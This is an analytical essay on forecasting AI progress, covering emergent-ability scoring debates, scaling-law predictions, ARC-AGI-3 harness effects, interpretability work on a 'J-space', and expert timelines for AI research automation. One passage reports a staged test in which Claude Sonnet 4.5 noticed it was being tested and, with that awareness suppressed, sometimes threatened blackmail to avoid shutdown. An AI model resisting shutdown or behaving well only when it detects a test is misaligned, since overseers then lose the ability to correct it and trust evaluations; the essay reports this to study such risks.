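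Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models. When they counted how many characters were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jumps in multiplication and addition became smooth improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two strict scoring methods accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers also made sudden abilities appear in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

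Wei and colleagues had already called this explanation incomplete at best, partly because sudden jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, since a model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability. When they scored LaMDA by the probabilities it gave to the options, its jumps disappeared.

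The question remained open, because Du, Zeng and colleagues used the same kind of score on other tests and still found a threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), they used two large multiple-choice exams, one in Chinese, to test models at different points in training. Performance began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level, whether they measured accuracy or the probability of the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in several continuous measures at once, such as the length and variety of the words a model produces. Strict scoring can't have caused these changes, though they need not correspond to a useful new ability.

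Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation works well for arithmetic and other tasks with long answers, but less well when the probability of the right answer itself stays near chance and then begins to rise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

The 2023 result does not show that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable, although Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported it under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". A curve can look smooth once researchers have tested all the models, even if nobody knew beforehand where it would go. To use the table above as a forecast, a developer would need to know how quickly the loss on that task falls. Strict scoring is also sometimes appropriate. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit number has little use for one with two wrong digits, so when models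 go from almost never getting it right to quite often getting it right, the jump is real for that person, whatever its cause.

### Predicting scores on particular tasks

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often small models predict the performance of large ones. Only 18 tasks (39 per cent) showed smooth, predictable improvement as pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden improvement.

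Results on the same task could also differ between studies. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used different architectures and a different number of answer choices. Some of these irregularities may be avoidable, since another task seemed to have no trend only because the models in one study had losses too similar to reveal one. Lourie and colleagues say their result applies to current practice and better methods might make these predictions reliable.

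Five months later, researchers at Apple reported much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion weights and predicted their accuracy directly from training compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. If Q is accuracy and C is compute, their formula is:

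−log Q = A ÷ C^α

A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. If ten times as much compute halves −log Q, for example, accuracy rises from 50 to 71 per cent, and another tenfold increase raises it to 84 per cent. On multiple-choice tests, the score is first adjusted so that guessing counts as zero.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted a formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points. The largest average error on any one benchmark was about 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. They also note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute, though some individual problems did not follow the trend.

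This is strong evidence that developers can predict some task scores. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their method can therefore predict how quickly an ability will improve after it has appeared, but not when models will first solve a task that all of them have failed so far.

Researchers can also improve the forecast by replacing average loss with a measure specific to the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) builds such measures from expert examples of the task. In one test, researchers used the first 80,000 steps of a model's training to predict its score after 1.4 million steps. The score was for HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. The forecast from average loss was off by 9 percentage points, and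 the one from the new measure by 0.3. But researchers must first choose the task and collect good examples of it, so they can't use this method to discover abilities that nobody thought to look for.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review from August, reports that models with the same pretraining loss tend to have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size and architecture, as long as they learned from the same data. Developers who want new abilities often change the data, so this general pattern may fail in the cases where they would most like to use it. The review also concludes that better scoring reduces the irregularity on individual tasks but doesn't remove it.

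Nearly all of this work predicts the results of pretraining. Reinforcement learning and the software around a model can both change its abilities without changing its pretraining loss.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. When the nonprofit ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup.

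Part of that leap could come from the scoring. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the formula for each completed level:

score = (actions a person needs ÷ actions the AI needs)²

A model that solved every level with ten times as many actions as a person would score 1 per cent. If it needed only 1.26 times as many, it would score 63 per cent. A steady gain in efficiency could therefore look like a sudden new ability, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic example.

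However, ARC Prize's observations suggest that this isn't the main explanation. Once a frontier model has worked out the rules of a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person does. The benchmark's designers did not foresee this, even though they had studied how models fail at the test. They had expected that models would still need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

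Astra also had a second score, 99.9 per cent. The model was the same, but it ran with different software between it and the game. In the standard setup, the software carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. With the other software, called the Provider Adapter, the model's private reasoning also carries over from one request to the next, and the software condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran Astra both ways at six settings for how much reasoning it does:

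| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard setup and maximum effort. In the standard setup, it scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with a little, and the published account does not explain why.

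OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest part of the conversation once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

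OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its scores, and it sells the service that provides them. But ARC Prize, which has no such interest, found a large effect in its own runs of Astra. It still uses the standard setup to compare companies' models, so that every model works under the same conditions. TNW notes that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the standard setup. The fair comparison is with Astra's score in that setup, 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement for one generation.

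A low score on such a test shows only that the model failed under those conditions. Someone may later find better software, instructions or ways to use the same weights. The microwave calculation rules out every possible design at a given power. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for tasks such as these games, so they can rarely show that a model is unable to do something, even though they can show when it is able to.

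The result is weaker evidence of how well Astra would do at work outside the games. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra matches people in general.

### How far interpretability has come

Researchers can now explain some of what goes on inside a model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) describes earlier work by Anthropic that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reasoned through several steps without writing them down, and how it planned the rhymes in a poem. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a more general method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

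Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say later. It works as follows:

1. At a given layer, researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activity would alter the activity at the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones.
2. They average the result over a thousand texts. This removes effects that depend on one particular text and leaves a single table of numbers for each layer.
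3. To read the activity in a new case, they multiply it by that table and convert the result into a ranked list of words.

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" was in neither the question nor the answer, but a pattern for "spider" appeared partway through Claude's calculation. To test whether this pattern affected the answer, the researchers replaced it with the one for "ant", and Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

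The researchers call this set of patterns the J-space. It makes up less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. When they removed it, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on problems that need several steps of reasoning fell almost to zero.

These experiments are much better evidence than a list of plausible words would be, because the researchers changed the activity and the answers changed as predicted. But the J-space arose during training without anyone at Anthropic designing it, and the company discovered it by experimenting on finished models. Engineers who build a microwave, by contrast, normally know beforehand which part heats the food.

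The lens can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and the lens finds little in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers also can't predict in general whether a given task will use the J-space. They don't know how the J-space changes with model size, or whether it appears gradually or abruptly during pretraining.

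That last gap matters most for predicting abilities. The lens works only on a trained model, so it can help explain how Claude answered a question but not what a future model will be able to do. To predict that, researchers would need a theory of how the architecture, data and training procedure produce the patterns found in a trained model. The lens might help them build one by giving them something definite to predict. A first test could be to predict the size at which a J-space appears, then train models to check the prediction.

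Until then, developers have to depend on testing, but the same research also exposed a weakness in testing. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It did not blackmail the executive, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space early on. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to noticing a test, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it notices the test, so developers can't assume it will behave the same way in real use.

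In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned of a "narrowing window" in which to understand AI. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports their argument that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of how it works, and that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems independently. The second claim goes further than RAND's finding that no disclosed system designs its own successors. The first is harder to judge because nobody has a good measure of understanding to compare with capability benchmarks. Interpretability researchers can explain things about today's models that they couldn't explain about any model a few years ago, but today's models are also larger and do more that needs explaining.

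## Forecasting the loop without a theory of capabilities

If developers can't derive a model's abilities from its design, they can't derive how much that model will help to build its successor either. Set out as an argument:

1. The strength of the feedback loop depends on how good the next model is at AI research.
2. Developers learn how good a model is at research only by training and testing it.
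3. Therefore they can't calculate the strength of the loop in advance.

The second premise is slightly too strong. Developers can predict some scores from smaller training runs, at least for tasks that the smaller models can already partly do. But nobody has a similar way to predict how well a model will judge whether a failed experiment deserves another attempt, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents judged badly. The conclusion also rules out only calculation from a design, so developers can still make estimates, some better than others.

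A small error in the estimate of loop gain leads to a larger forecast error with each trip round the loop. Suppose a developer knows that loop gain lies between 0.8 and 1.2. After one trip, a 1 per cent improvement leads to a further improvement of between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent, which is a fairly good forecast. After ten trips, the range is from 0.1 to 6.2 per cent. A developer who tests each model as it appears can correct the estimate every few months, but anyone who forecasts the tenth model today has no test results from the nine before it.

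### No proof of a ceiling and no proof of growth

Nobody can show from the design of today's models that their successors must stop improving at some level, or that they will be good enough at research to keep an intelligence explosion going. Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and ideas getting harder to find are still evidence, as is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but neither can prove what a model that nobody has trained yet will be able to do.

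In March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini reached a similar position in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025). He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years. He also wouldn't be surprised if, after five years, they had only become cheaper and better in ordinary ways. He thought something in between was more likely than either, but that people should have wide margins of error.

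Carlini's main reason is that nobody has found a law that limits language models. Physics explains why neither a tower nor a hot-air balloon can reach the Moon. People who think language models face a similar limit usually name something the models will never do, but they have no physical law to support the claim. Carlini made this mistake himself around 2021, when he was fairly sure that training a model to predict the next word would never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He asks doubters to commit in advance to a specific limit, and to change their minds if a model exceeds it.

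He also thought that any optimist who claims a machine can do everything a person can must show it, and can't just challenge others to prove it impossible. But once a trend has held over six orders of magnitude, he wasn't sure whether the burden of proof falls on those who expect three more or those who expect the trend to break. He still believed that something would limit exponential growth, though he had "no earthly idea what that limitation will be".

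Carlini gives a historical example for each side. Precision machinery and computer chips helped make their successors. NASA, by contrast, started in 1958 with 0.1 per cent of the US federal budget. Its share grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, to about 4 per cent, then halved within five years. The last astronaut left the Moon in 1972. Perfect knowledge of rockets would not have been enough to predict this, because the limit was what taxpayers would pay for. Even a complete theory of AI capabilities would therefore leave part of the forecast uncertain, since the loop also needs money and chips.

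In 2025 Carlini said he would become much more sceptical of rapid growth unless, within a year or two, someone showed how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one. Anthropic has come close to meeting that condition with an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of a stronger model. The result removes one reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the gains will grow.

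Wide margins are a good starting point, but a forecast also needs probabilities. "Both are possible" is true whether an explosion has a 5 per cent or a 50 per cent chance, and a government would want to prepare very differently in the two cases.

### Engines before thermodynamics

People often predict things they can't explain. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824. In between, the engineer John Smeaton built a small experimental engine, changed one thing at a time and recorded the results. He had no correct theory of heat, but he could use his tables to proportion large engines. AI developers do much the same when they use small training runs to plan a large one. Observed regularities were enough to improve engines, and they may also be enough to forecast the loop.

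This is a good objection, and it shows that forecasters can say something useful before anyone explains how models work. But a regularity is least reliable when the process behind it changes. Smeaton's tables described Newcomen's design, which cooled the whole cylinder at every stroke. James Watt's separate condenser kept the cylinder hot and saved a lot of coal, and nobody could have predicted that saving by extending Smeaton's figures. The figures also couldn't show the limit of improvement, which Carnot's theory eventually established. For example, an engine that takes in heat at 100 °C and gives it off at 20 °C can turn at most about 21 per cent of that heat into work.

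Recursive self-improvement would change the process that produces trends in AI. Most of the historical record describes people doing research with increasing computing power, so it can't show what happens when AI does most of that research.

But the change is gradual. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D, so the newest data include some of its effect. The trend is therefore a reasonable guide to the next six months but a poor one to the next ten generations. The reply also doesn't establish whether progress will end up faster or slower than the trend.

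An early 2026 post on LessWrong, *METR Time Horizons*, shows how hard it is to predict whether AI progress will speed up or slow down. It found that the length of task AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing budgets. The reasoning is sensible, because a developer can easily raise that share from 1 to 10 per cent but can at most double a share of 50 per cent. METR then found faster progress at Anthropic in 2026, though on a different measure and at only one company.

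### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast is to assume a measured trend will continue. The forecast here starts from 15 points a year on a capability index, close to the recent pace of the best models on Epoch AI's index. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is a speed-up of 1.9, and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. To translate points into work, the table uses the rule of thumb that every five points double the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. Naam describes and then criticises this rule in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

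| Speed-up | Index points in a year | Doublings of task length | One-hour tasks become |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 | 8 hours |
| 1.3 | about 20 | 3.9 | 15 hours |
| 1.9 | about 29 | 5.7 | 52 hours |
| 3 | 45 | 9 | 512 hours |

METR's range therefore runs from two days to about three months of work. Even an exact figure for the current speed-up would leave next year uncertain. The index would gain about 37 points if the speed-up rose steadily from 1.9 to 3 over the year, but 24 if it fell steadily to 1.3.

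Without a theory of capabilities, the forecast has to assume that the index will keep gaining points and that those points can be converted into useful work. Naam criticised the conversion in a piece published on 21 November 2026. Using the companies' own records, he calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the index are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

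A constant gap of that size would only delay the predicted outcome, because about seven doublings would close even a 100-fold gap. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is widening. Between June and October, the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew much more slowly than in the extrapolations.

The choice of 80 per cent matters, though. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. A forecaster who required only 50 per cent reliability would report a task length of roughly two hours and rapid progress. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, so neither reading cleanly measures the models.

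### Growth models

Growth models include the feedback from AI to research, so they can describe a change of pace that a straight-line forecast can't. But they need estimates of how much each gain in capability adds to research, and those estimates come from existing AI models.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts, recently had to revise such a model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's report that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast, by the project's director Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

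They dealt with the surprise partly by filtering simulated futures. They simulated many, each with different values for the unknown quantities, and kept only those in which the speed-up reaches 1.7 in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is February 2027. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the median date moved later.

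Filtering is the right response if the model is sound and the world has simply turned out to be one of its unlikely cases. But a 4 per cent result is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose a forecaster had been 80 per cent confident in the model, and thought that if it was wrong, a speed-up this large had a 30 per cent chance. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster's confidence should fall to:

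(0.8 × 0.04) ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 35 per cent

METR's estimate may also be too high, which would make the surprise smaller. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis highly preliminary and say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong.

They also tried several simpler methods. One extends the recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, and gives July or September 2027 for SAR. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its R&D done by AI gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. These dates are close together, but most of the methods use recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic's recent pace is temporary, all the dates could be too early.

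### Asking experts

A survey of experts can cancel out their independent mistakes but not the ones they share, and none of the experts has a theory of capabilities to contribute.

The wording of the question also matters. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 25 AI experts from 2025. All but two said that an intelligence explosion could follow if AI took over AI research, and 20 considered the risk both severe and urgent. An expert can agree that an explosion "could" happen whether they give it a 5 per cent or a 95 per cent chance. The answers show that most of these experts take the possibility seriously, but not how likely they think it is or when they expect it.

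The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks forecasters when they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers its expert panel gave in April and May. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions. The institute also says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Both groups answered about six months before METR published its report on Anthropic.

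### Looking inside a company

Inspectors inside a company can measure the loop as it is now. They can see unreleased models, so they know about a change of pace months before outsiders do. Inspection relies less than the other methods on the missing theory of capabilities when measuring the present, but just as much when forecasting the future, because an inspector can test Anthropic's newest model but not the one it will help to build.

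On 18 November OpenAI published its own measurements. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that these data were richer than those in METR's published report and led to a much more modest conclusion. iXBT reports that OpenAI's best models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch's estimate for the industry since late 2024 was 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is about 1.2 times the industry rate, but this compares one company with the whole industry over a different period.

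OpenAI also found a better way to ask staff how useful AI is. It asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of its computing power. If 60 per cent of a team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). Anthropic's staff had claimed a factor of 12 in informal Slack polls. The companies and models differ, but people probably think harder when the question is about giving up colleagues.

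The same staff said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One pretraining researcher believed they were still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all confident that this would last. This researcher works inside the loop but still can't say how good the next model will be at judging ideas.

Inspection also depends on the inspectors' independence. According to Mother Jones, one co-author of METR's report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR says its updated policy would require someone in that position to withdraw. The offer matters more than usual because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence, though it doesn't show that the estimate is biased.

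### How the forecasts have moved

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, thezvi reports. METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 by October. That is above Greenblatt's range, but how far off he was depends on whether he meant the average for the year or the pace at its end, which thezvi doesn't specify. A speed-up that rose steadily from 1 in January to 1.7 in December would average 1.35, just above his range. The bottom of METR's range is also 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's.

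The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of an intelligence explosion. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it, coding agents substantially speed up AI R&D in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

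In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. A major reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The size of that speedup surprised them eleven months later, and if METR is right, they had revised their estimate in the wrong direction.

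The forecasts soon began to move back to earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has reached that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By August he gave SAR, a more demanding milestone, a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. According to thezvi, Eli Lifland moved his median for SAR from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report.

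A forecast that moves by three years after one report depends heavily on that report. Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, and the project deserves credit for letting anyone check its old numbers. But its record is also a practical reason to use wide margins like Carlini's, because the next report could move the date by years again.

The 2025 scenario has done well or badly depending on the measure. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario's figure for the length of real research tasks AI can complete was too high by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right if, as Anthropic's researchers told METR, AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, because an assistant can save time without completing long tasks alone.

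Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a widely used method of training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, says AI has progressed faster than he forecast. Speaking for himself in November 2026, he gave two recent reasons for expecting faster progress: AI's results in mathematics and computer science, and the METR report. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes his reasoning about the first. Christiano argued that AI produced more advances in mathematics during October than there had been in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but said it also attracts far more investment. The comparison is suggestive, but testing a new training method may take weeks, while a computer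 can check many proofs in minutes.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that no quantitative model or set of similar past events can supply a probability of an AI takeover, so any figure is a subjective opinion. His own estimate still has some value because he has followed the field closely for years, but nobody can check it by repeating a calculation.

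The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave two forecasts that month, one for AI research and one for every field. Buntz, in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, quotes the first, and The Long Game, another podcast, quotes the second. They join the other forecasts of 2026 in the table:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May | AGI: AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
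| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | SAR: AI researchers alone preferable to the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | TED-AI: AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
| thezvi, November | SAR | Somewhat under 50 per cent in 2027 |
| Patel, 13 November | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months |
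| Patel, November | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence: AI much better than humans at almost everything | About one in three within a year, if nothing slows development |

The table over-represents people who expect rapid progress, because they publish dates more often. Naam thinks the evidence suggests superintelligence isn't imminent, but doesn't give an alternative date. Mother Jones reports that even most people who worry about AI takeover think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

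### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of the forecasts in the table differ because they are about different events. Patel's two forecasts are years apart but consistent, because AI could match the best AI researchers long before it matched the best lawyers and doctors. Christiano also separates the chance of superintelligence from the risk of what it might do. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi) reports that he puts the risk of losing control of AI within a year at closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers go ahead at full speed.

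A forecast's conditions matter as much as its definitions. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown when it gives its dates, and Christiano assumes for his one-in-three estimate that nothing slows development. If governments or companies do slow development, a late arrival would not show that either forecast was wrong.

The forecasts of 2050 and 2027 differ mostly because the forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress. Different definitions can't explain a gap of more than twenty years. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, but TED-AI is at least as demanding, since it requires AI to beat the top experts, not just the 90th percentile. Lifland and colleagues still give it a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028. The panel answered before METR's report, and some of its members may since have changed their minds.

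The main factual dispute is whether AI is already causing a lasting acceleration. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests it is, while OpenAI's index shows only a small increase. Both findings can be true, because two companies can progress at different speeds. People also disagree about causes. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but this doesn't settle how much AI contributed. METR attributes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI and none to faster growth in training compute. But spending pays for staff and experiments besides training compute, so the two accounts overlap more than they seem to.

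Another dispute is about how well benchmark scores reflect AI's usefulness in real research. Lifland and colleagues' simple methods treat recent gains as steps towards replacing researchers, while Naam thinks the scores increasingly overstate what AI can do at work. Better definitions would help only a little here, because both sides could agree on what counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher and still disagree about how many more index points it would take to build one. No model has yet reached that level, and no theory gives the number.
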